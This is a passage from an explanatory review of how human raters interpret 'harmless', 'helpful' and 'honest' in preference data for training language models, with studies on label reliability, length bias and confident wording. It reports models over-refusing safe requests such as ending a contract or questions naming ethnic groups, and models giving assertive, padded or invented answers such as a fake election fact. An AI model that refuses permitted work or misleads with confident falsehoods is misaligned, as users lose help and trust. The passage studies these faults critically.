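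A better definition would not have removed this problem. Raters for BeaverTails, a later dataset from another group, checked each answer against 14 listed kinds of harm before ranking pairs by harmfulness. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of the preferred answers in that dataset were harmful too.

The failed answers won for a similar reason. A string of punctuation can't insult anyone or explain how to steal a car, so it is less harmful than almost any answer that engages with the request. Raters who chose it were using the word "harmless" correctly. Anthropic wanted more than harmlessness from a good answer, but the question covered only harmlessness.

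### Asking for the more harmful answer

Anthropic asked raters to choose the *more harmful* of two answers, and the training data lists the other one as preferred. This should produce the same labels as asking for the less harmful answer. But it changes what the label means, because a rater who clicks on an insult has judged the insult and may hardly have looked at the other answer.

The question also determined how the conversation continued, because the rater replied to whichever answer they had picked. Each turn built on the better answer in the helpfulness task and on the worse one in red-teaming, so after a few turns of red-teaming the model was continuing a conversation in which it had already misbehaved. Bai and colleagues wanted raters to be able to exploit the model fully, but they came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Beyond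 the first turn, the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, in which the model explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the user out of it. The researchers nicknamed a model that replies this way a "hostage negotiator".

They recommend that other developers ask raters to choose the better answer. In early versions of the experiment, however, raters who were trying to provoke harm sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful answer at the same time, and they often made errors as a result. Some of these raters presumably knew what "harmful" meant but clicked on the wrong answer.

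### How far the labels hold up

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's labels by scoring each pair with eight high-ranking reward models from other developers and counting how many agreed with the original label.

| Reward models agreeing with the label | Harmless data | Helpful data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% |
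| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| All eight | 22.3% | 42.4% |

All eight reward models agreed with the label about half as often in the harmless data as in the helpful data. This does not show that raters got harmlessness wrong, because all eight contradicted the label about equally rarely in both halves. The difference comes from pairs on which the models disagreed with one another, which make up 70% of the harmless data and 51% of the helpful data. Reward models also reflect the views of whoever supplied their training data, so they are not a neutral standard of harm.

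To find out what caused the disagreements, Yeh and colleagues had three people re-label 160 of the pairs, half of them from the harmless data. Like Anthropic, they gave no strict definitions, but they added the options "both are good" and "both are bad" and asked for an explanation each time. The three raters often chose "both are bad" for the harmless pairs, and they agreed more on these pairs than on the helpful ones. If differing ideas of harm had been the main cause of the disagreements, agreement on the harmless pairs should have been lower. It seems people can often agree that two answers are both unacceptable and still have no good basis for ranking them.

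Among the pairs that the majority called bad on both sides, Yeh and colleagues traced 39% to harmful advice in both answers and 36% to false or irrelevant content in both. They attributed the other 25% to differing criteria, such as how much weight a person gives to helpfulness relative to harmlessness. Differing criteria also accounted for 29% of the cases in which the three could not agree, and differing thresholds for 37%. People with different thresholds agree about what is wrong with an answer but not about how bad it is. They may well rank a pair the same way, and their difference shows up only when they have the option to reject both answers. The sample took equal numbers from each level of reward model agreement, so these shares don't apply to the dataset as a whole.

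The researchers then cleaned the data by reversing the labels that all eight models contradicted and removing the harmless pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label. In many of the removed pairs, both responses were bad. A model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data in 77% of 100 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Because the researchers made both changes together, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from removing pairs.

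### Whose idea of harm

None of this means that people share one idea of harm. The harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistencies came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). All 100 raters lived in the United States and scored the same 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about trafficking children across borders. For scores in between, raters were told to follow their own values. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

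Raters who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more heavily gave higher ratings. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. These effects were small. Background and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits, such as between political views and experience of online abuse. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts.

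Individuals differed in ways that their demographics do not capture. When GPT-4.1 was given a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's ratings of the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. So each person's ratings are partly consistent, even though the same person can also rate similar prompts inconsistently. This consistency may come from a personal idea of harm or from a habit of using the top or bottom of the scale. Such a habit would largely cancel out in a preference comparison.

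Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime also drew higher ratings, while features such as psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. Some people may take "harmful" to mean physically dangerous, while others may count psychological harm but consider it less serious. The ratings are consistent with either interpretation, and neither would be a mistake, since the instructions appealed to people's own values.

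Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to recover each rater's idea of harm from the labels alone. They start from a list of 483 concepts that can appear in a text, such as ammunition. For each rater, they then fit a simple model of the form

P(unsafe) = sigmoid(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃)

Each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The weights w cannot be negative, so a concept can only push a text toward "unsafe", and a text with none of the relevant concepts counts as safe. An alternative version learns rules instead of weights. One rater's rule might be "mentions a weapon", which would be treating "harmful" as "about a dangerous subject". Another's might be "mentions a weapon and the model complies", which would be treating it as "gives dangerous help".

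The researchers first tested the method on labels from language models, where it predicted more than 80% of the labels and recovered differences that the researchers had planted. They then applied it to DICES, a 2023 collection of safety judgments by people of varied backgrounds. They report finding demographic groups with different safety priorities, as well as cases where raters had misread the instructions or the policy was unclear. For example, they describe how a rater told to judge only the model's answer may judge the whole exchange, and so mark a polite refusal to help build a bomb as unsafe. That would be a true reinterpretation, but it would do less damage in a preference comparison, because both answers follow the same prompt.

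A fitted model of this kind shows which texts a rater calls unsafe, but not why. A rater who puts no weight on insults may think the policy doesn't cover them, or may personally not mind them. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between an ambiguous policy and a difference of values is often blurry, because clarifying the policy usually means choosing someone's values.

### Vague safety instructions at OpenAI

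*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) says that raters without precise instructions may fall back on personal biases, and that models trained on the results can become overly cautious or judgmental. In one task where OpenAI's own instructions left gaps, raters ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favored answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help someone in another country. These raters seem to have understood the purpose of a safe answer but assumed the user was much like themselves. The paper doesn't say how many raters did this, and it gives no comparable example of raters rewarding a judgmental refusal.

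OpenAI had asked raters to collect diverse answers to each prompt, but during the project it had to explain even the word "diverse" and add examples. The researchers reviewed a sample of the raters' work every week to look for such gaps in the instructions. Their proposed remedy, splitting safety into separate rules that a language model checks, is discussed with the evidence on clearer instructions.

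### From harmlessness data to over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem early in their project. Many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They explain that "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on a red-teaming prompt and is much easier to learn than being helpful. Reward models trained mainly on harmlessness did far worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training, without changing the raters' judgments.

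Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly. They trained three older models, none with extensive safety training, separately on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on the full dataset minus every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then gave the models the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, a public test for over-refusal, and sampled 25 answers to each. The table shows how often the models refused safe prompts.

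| Model | Helpful data only | Full data | Full data without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Refusals of unsafe prompts also rose, from at most 1.4% with the helpful data to between 44% and 63% with the full data. Many of these were not real refusals, because the researchers detected them by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model says it doesn't understand. One model gave that reply when asked how to terminate a contract. Such replies are to be expected when so many of the preferred answers in the training data were failures. The training method probably strengthened the effect, because it began by training the models to imitate the preferred answers directly, whereas the comparisons influenced Anthropic's models only through a reward model's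 scores.

The researchers also put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe questions about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% for "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Removing the conversations with identity terms, about 4% of the data, lowered the refusal rate for nearly every term. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half of the dataset, and "old" and "young" in the helpful half, so the models had probably learned to connect some groups with harm. That connection came from the prompts raters wrote, and they could have written them without misreading "harmless", since someone who rightly considers racist answers harmful will try to provoke them by naming ethnic and religious groups.

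Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset. About half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often treating a loss of helpfulness as unavoidable if models are to be safe. The audit suggests that part of this loss comes from poor data. For example, refusing to explain how to end a contract makes a model less helpful without making it safer.

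It is harder to say whether raters' understanding of "harmless" contributes to over-refusal. To test this, a developer would have to collect judgments of the same answers under different definitions of harm and train a model on each set. None of these studies did so, and OpenAI's experience shows that over-refusal can arise without any misunderstanding. In the paper on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues used raters who knew the company's policies, had labeled similar prompts for months and had detailed scoring guidelines. The first model trained on their data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation, which the researchers traced to the mix of examples. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model's training data rewarded refusals three times as often as it penalized them. Safety data made up just 1% of that training data.

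The researchers manually added bad refusals to correct the imbalance, then retrained the model. In their blind evaluation, the new model produced no disallowed content but still refused about 15% of safe prompts, compared with 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness. The paper doesn't establish whether the remaining refusals came from the raters' own caution or from the balance of the data.

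## "Helpful" read as long and detailed

Raters who compare two answers for helpfulness choose the longer one somewhat more often. One explanation is that they believe a fuller answer helps more. Length is then part of the *meaning* they give "helpful", and they are reinterpreting the criterion if the developer wanted something else. The other explanation is that length works as a *surface cue* for raters who hold no such belief. They would sincerely say that they look for accuracy or relevance, but the longer answer still strikes them as better. Stating the intended meaning may correct raters who thought that thoroughness was the point, but raters who already agree that padding is worthless would learn nothing new from it.

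### OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's verbosity

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it said the model was "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes. One was bias in the training data, because its raters, whom it called trainers, "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The other was over-optimization, in which training pushes a model so far toward high reward scores that the scores no longer reflect what people want. OpenAI gave no figures and did not say how much each cause contributed.

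OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive." These raters may have sincerely counted comprehensiveness as help, or, as "look" suggests, they may have judged answers by appearance. They may also have done both, valuing comprehensive answers and using length as a quick sign of them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT, whose published instructions discouraged overly long answers. If ChatGPT's raters had similar instructions, some of them rewarded what they had been told to avoid.

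### Training on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to measure how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length, using three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, human raters had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on the technical forum StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model had written one answer under a prompt designed to make it better and the other under a prompt designed to make it worse, so nobody chose between them.

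The researchers first trained small language models (Llama, with 7 billion parameters) in the usual way. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, or word pieces. To find the source of the higher reward scores, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. A model that had learned to write better answers of a given length would score higher within the bins. On WebGPT, such improvements made up 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from writing longer answers. Few WebGPT bins contained answers from both before and after training, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a model they had held closer to its starting point. Improvements within bins then made up 15% of the gain.

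Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1, and one of 230 scores 0.53, whether or not it is correct. The researchers kept the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They then used simulated raters, built on OpenAI models, to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 new prompts.

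| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on preferences. The raters were simulated, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such raters favor long answers themselves. As a check, they had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on length, but their win rate was only 48%, compared with 56% for the trained model. The judges were therefore responding to something besides length. Singhal and colleagues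 suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition and other strange text, so the model could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%. If they are right, a reward for length can also produce real detail. No people judged the results, so we don't know what human raters would have thought of them.

### How much of the problem comes from raters

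WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets in which recruited raters made the choices, and they favored length only mildly, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.23 in the longer answer's favor. The reward model's scores nevertheless followed length closely. The model predicted the raters' choices 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer.

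Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, including in the great majority of pairs it confidently got wrong. Apparently, little else in the data was as easy for the model to learn as length.

The researchers then changed the data in two ways. First, they removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This eliminated the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On Stack, the reward model was still right 61.9% of the time, and a language model trained with it wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the normally trained model in 57% of comparisons. The other change kept all of the raters' original choices and added pairs in which a losing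 answer to the right question beat a winning answer to a different question. This halved the correlation on WebGPT, to 0.35, and slightly raised accuracy. The added pairs lean a little toward shorter answers, which may explain part of the drop in correlation.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that the problem starts with imbalances in the preference data but comes mainly from reward models. Interviewing raters would therefore be of limited use to a developer. Interviews might explain the 55.7%, but not why a reward model trained on that data showed a correlation of 0.72.

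Another reward model, trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, gave scores whose correlation with length was about −0.3. Anthropic's raters had clicked on the *more harmful* answer, so a general preference for longer text would also have left the shorter answer marked as preferred. Short refusals are also often less harmful. The negative correlation therefore does not establish that raters favor length only when judging helpfulness, which would suggest that they take "helpful" to mean long.

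### Lawyers judge reversed lengths

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people. In the study, 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", which the researchers set by telling the model how much depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance to aim for. For each task, a lawyer either compared the answers in pairs or scored each one against a rubric written by legal experts.

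Pairwise comparisons matched the intended order much better than rubric scores did. Lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while it received the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When all judgments of a task were pooled, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 for a rubric. However, the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

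Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the length relation reversed. The excellent answer stayed the same. Claude rewrote the weaker one to a new length:

new length = 2 × length of excellent answer − old length of weaker answer

If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new version of the weaker answer had about 2,600. It was now 600 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 600 words shorter.

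| Excellent answer compared with | Judgments | Excellent chosen before | Excellent chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The win rate fell by 26.7 points overall after the reversal (95% confidence interval 11 to 41). To estimate length's share of the original preference, Yang and colleagues wrote the win rate as 50 + Q + L before the reversal and 50 + Q − L after it, where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance (confidence interval roughly 43% to 94%).

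The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changed. Yang and colleagues warn that they can't separate length from substance. A longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting may have changed its quality in other ways, so the lawyers may have switched to the longer answers because those answers had become better.

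Some details of the original data suggest that the lawyers used length as a cue. The size of the length gap made little difference: lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was under about 340 words and 65.7% when it was over 960. If they were crediting each extra piece of analysis, larger gaps should have mattered more, unless extra analysis quickly stops adding value. The lawyers also worked fast. Half of the comparisons took less than two minutes, yet in half of the pairs the answers differed by about 600 words or more, which would take over two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The three comparisons in a task reused the same three answers, so the lawyers had more time with each text than this suggests. Even so, Yang and colleagues think that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

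The rubric scores suggest that the longer answers made few additional points that the experts had thought worth listing. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items concerned the six qualities that the researchers had varied, mostly completeness. Yet on individual items, answers from different levels earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones on 14.1% of these comparisons and lower on 10.5%. However, a rubric can miss things an experienced lawyer would value, such as strategic judgment.

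### Chinese and clinical answers

The preference for length has limits. In *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), 29 professional raters compared Chinese-language answers three at a time. They tended to favor the longer of two answers when the difference in length was moderate, but the shorter when it was very large. The paper describes these tendencies as not very pronounced. In the training data labeled by people, preferred answers averaged 440 characters and rejected ones 433. In the data labeled by GPT-4o, the averages were 458 and 394, although the two sets contained different numbers of prompts and may not be strictly comparable.

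These raters worked under unusually close supervision. Their guidelines defined helpfulness partly as avoiding "excessive or redundant information", two people judged each prompt independently, and reviewers checked samples of the work. Raters averaged about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Any of these conditions could have weakened the preference for length, but the study had no comparison group that worked without them.

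If raters value detail until it becomes padding, we would expect their preference for longer answers to reverse when the gap in length is large. But the same reversal could occur if raters use length as a cue for quality and very long answers look tiring to read, and some of those answers may just have been bad. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar curve in reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The models' scores rose with length among short answers, leveled off among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly among the longest.

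In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons that more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries had made between answers from 13 language models. The winning answers were systematically longer. However, clinicians marked 49.6% of longer answers as inaccurate or misleading, compared with 24.1% of shorter ones. Length did not necessarily cause the errors, since harder cases may call for longer answers and the models did not all face the same cases.

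Clinicians rarely preferred the more dangerous answer, though the title could suggest that they often did. In about 5,160 comparisons where the same clinician had also scored both answers, the preferred answer had a lower score for harmlessness in 4.0% and a lower score for accuracy in 2.1%. Ties were much more common. The preferred answer scored no better than the other on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons and no better on accuracy in 39.0%.

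Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. Surface features, as they call them, did slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness together, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.588 against 0.551. They conclude that surface plausibility drives much of the gap between preference and safety. But their surface features include the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and a complete answer to a medical question is arguably a more helpful one. A model with all the features reaches only 0.731, so the two groups also overlap heavily. The result therefore doesn't show how much length alone matters.

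### When detail really does help

One objection to all of these findings is that people prefer longer answers because longer answers are often better. Yang and colleagues make this point about law, where good work is long because it deals with edge cases and competing interpretations. A rater who rewards useful detail has not misread "helpful" under any of the published definitions, or been misled by length.

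Sample answers from Singhal and colleagues' experiment show that a longer answer can be better in one case and worse in another. One question asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before preference training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it chose iron nails and aluminum nails and explained why a magnet wouldn't work on the other mixtures. The longer answer is clearly better. Another user asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was one sentence about muscle memory. The later one took seven sentences, brought in medications and lifestyle changes, and attributed staying in bed mostly to "choice and comfort". If a rater chose the longer answer both times, statistics on length would count the two choices the same way.

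A figure such as 55.7% can include raters who rightly rewarded better content, raters who think more detail is always more helpful, and raters who were swayed by length alone. The reply is a good reason not to call the whole figure a bias, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation, because the lawyers decided quickly and the longer answers seldom earned extra points on the rubrics.

### A contrast pair that could decide

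A contrast pair is two answers that differ in only one feature. Yang and colleagues' reversed pairs come close, but the rewritten answers could have gained content as well as length. A better test would vary the number of useful points separately from the number of words.

Suppose a user's basil is wilting although they water it every day. A short answer gives three tips: let the soil dry out, check that the pot drains, and move the plant into more light. A padded answer gives the same tips but also restates the question, remarks that basil is a popular herb, and repeats the tips at the end. A third answer is as long as the padded one but leaves out the drainage tip. Raters would see these answers in pairs, in random order and mixed in with ordinary work.

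| Pair | Rater who values more content | Rater swayed by length | Rater who also dislikes padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short with three tips, or padded with three | No preference | Padded | Short |
| Padded with three tips, or equally long with two | Three tips | No preference | Three tips |
| Short with three tips, or padded with two | Short | Padded | Short |

The last pair is the most informative because it sets content against length. Someone other than the raters would first have to confirm that the answers contain the intended tips and that the padding adds nothing useful. A developer would need about 600 independent judgments of one type of pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a lean as small as WebGPT's 55.7%. Detecting an effect as large as the one among the lawyers would need far fewer.

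"Detailed" can mean covering many points or explaining one of them well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for producing pairs of answers that would separate the two meanings. A language model first rewrites an answer so that it sounds comprehensive but touches on many aspects without much detail. It then writes another version of roughly the same length that explains the most relevant aspect in depth. A rater who regularly picks the broad version is rewarding coverage, or the appearance of it, rather than length.

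The developer still couldn't tell from choices alone why a rater prefers the padded basil answer. The rater may pick it because it seems to contain more advice, or because they think a long reply shows care and so is more helpful. To distinguish these reasons, the developer could ask the rater to list the tips in each answer and then choose again. A rater who had used length as a shortcut for content should now drop the padded answer, while one who values length for its own sake should keep it. Asking raters directly for their reasons would take less work, provided that people can report what influenced them.

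## "Honest" read as confident

A rater can take "honest" in at least three ways. An honest answer may be one that is true, one that expresses only as much confidence as the model has grounds for, or one that sounds sure, since people often trust a witness who doesn't hesitate.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila, and the model gets about 60% of such questions right.

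| Answer | True | Sincere about uncertainty | Sounds sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's definitely Port Vila." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not certain." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It's definitely Luganville." | No | No | Yes |
| "I think it's Luganville, but I'm not certain." | No | Yes | No |

A rater who judges honesty by truth has no reason to prefer either of the first two answers. A rater who judges it by sincerity prefers the second answer, and even the fourth, to the first. A rater who judges it by how confident an answer sounds considers the first and third equally good.

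Researchers call the second sense calibration. When a calibrated model says it is 60% sure, it is right 60% of the time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training reward that encourages this by adding a penalty for misplaced confidence to the usual point for a correct answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the reward is c − (c − q)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². The derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right. When p is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 if the model says 60% and 0.20 if it says 100%. A reward for correctness alone gives an average of 0.6 in both cases.

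Raters can't tell from a single answer whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the answer names the capital of Vanuatu, they can look up whether it is correct, and they can judge even more easily how sure it sounds, but they can't see how often the model is right about similar questions.

Some definitions combine the first two senses. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring honesty from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not, while "I don't know" gets 3. An answer that expresses no doubt counts as confident.

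### Broken links and the US election

Anthropic's 2022 guidance also covered both senses of "honest", asking for fact-checking and humility. Raters were told that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, which Bai and colleagues describe as among the easiest lies to expose. The researchers had expected raters to do little fact-checking. To a rater who never opens the link, the answer with the address looks better sourced, and that rater may be using "honest" in an ordinary sense.

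The researchers also tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the better answer 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong about three pairs. In the better answer of each pair, the assistant admitted ignorance, while the worse answer was thorough, sophisticated in tone and misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how the US presidential election works. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it reports the results of a supposed search, names a government website, and claims that there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs at least 250. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model strongly preferred the second answer.

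This example is weaker evidence about raters than it looks. Anthropic researchers wrote the bad answer, but the reward model had learned only from model-written text, so it may have failed because the material was unfamiliar. The bad answer is also much longer. "I don't know" is honest but gives the user almost nothing, so a rater asked for the more *helpful and honest* answer would have to weigh one quality against the other. Anthropic's training did not make its models less truthful overall. The larger ones improved on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and Bai and colleagues think the instruction about lying probably helped.

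*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared answers from models with web search. Voters favored answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In a Bradley-Terry model, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. The voters were also judging by personal preference, and nobody had asked them to reward honesty.

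### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by having five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, they added an instruction to the prompt. One instruction told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the subject, and another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Raters saw the user's request and the answers but not these added instructions.

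Three separate groups of raters judged the resulting 1,500 answers. The first gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The second marked which of several types of error each answer contained. The third rated how assertive and complex each answer was, and these ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. The researchers then labeled 300 answers for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

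| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, raters | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, but the raters reported the fewest there. For each error that raters reported, the researchers found about eleven in the assertive answers, five in the ordinary ones and fewer than two in the cautious ones. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

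The exact ratios are uncertain. The 300 labels covered all five versions, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on 60 answers at most. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four raters' marks. If they did the same here, an error that only one rater in four noticed would not have counted as noticed, which would exaggerate both how often raters missed errors and how much the versions differed. But the direction is the same for both kinds of error, and raters also reported fewer errors in answers that other raters had found assertive, whether or not there had been a hidden instruction.

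Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether assertiveness raises quality ratings or good answers seem more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so raters may have given a cautious response a low score because it didn't answer the question.

These results don't show that raters took "honest" to mean "assertive". The instructions asked the raters who marked errors whether the response was factually incorrect, and told them to check with Google or Wikipedia. That question spelled out the first sense of "honest", but the assertive tone still affected what they reported, so tone was a surface cue here. The raters who scored overall quality could use any standard, so they had no intended meaning to depart from.

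*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of confident wording by changing only words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely" while keeping the content fixed. Each of 800 crowdworkers read one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others omitted a step, contained a contradiction or included an invented detail. Confident wording lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, which would reduce a 50% chance to 38%. It had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. The estimate combines sound and faulty explanations, so confident wording may have made people reluctant to report any error, whether or not it was real. If the result applies to preference comparisons, confident wording may help a bad answer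 mainly by hiding its faults, not by making it more appealing.

### When one bad impression affects every score

In their earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked whether raters were paying attention by including some answers that came from the right model but replied to a different prompt. Raters scored these mismatched answers lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of the raters were reading the answers.

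In the same check, raters rightly marked mismatched answers as irrelevant, and rightly did not mark them as more repetitive or worse formatted. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although pairing an answer with the wrong question does not make a true statement false. The instructions had told them to judge facts "regardless of what the request said" and to keep the criteria separate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a quick opinion of the whole answer and let it influence each later judgment, which psychologists call a halo effect.

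Another possible explanation is that raters take "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong as an answer to this question", so they would mark an accurate gin recipe as incorrect if the question was about repairing a bicycle. That would be a reinterpretation, and a definition with an example might correct it. But it doesn't explain the extra self-contradictions nearly as well as spill-over from the rater's overall impression does, so spill-over seems more likely, at least as part of the cause.

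Spill-over makes a separate honesty score less useful, because a rater impressed by an assured answer may also score it higher for honesty, whatever they think the word means. Overall scores also reflected truth only weakly. In Hosking and colleagues' analysis, refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

### How raters treat expressions of doubt

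Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of doubt and certainty in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's. Phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Since each comparison has one preferred and one rejected text, a text with such a phrase was preferred about 47% of the time. Phrases of strong certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore leaned against doubt without favoring strong certainty, and plain statements with neither did best.

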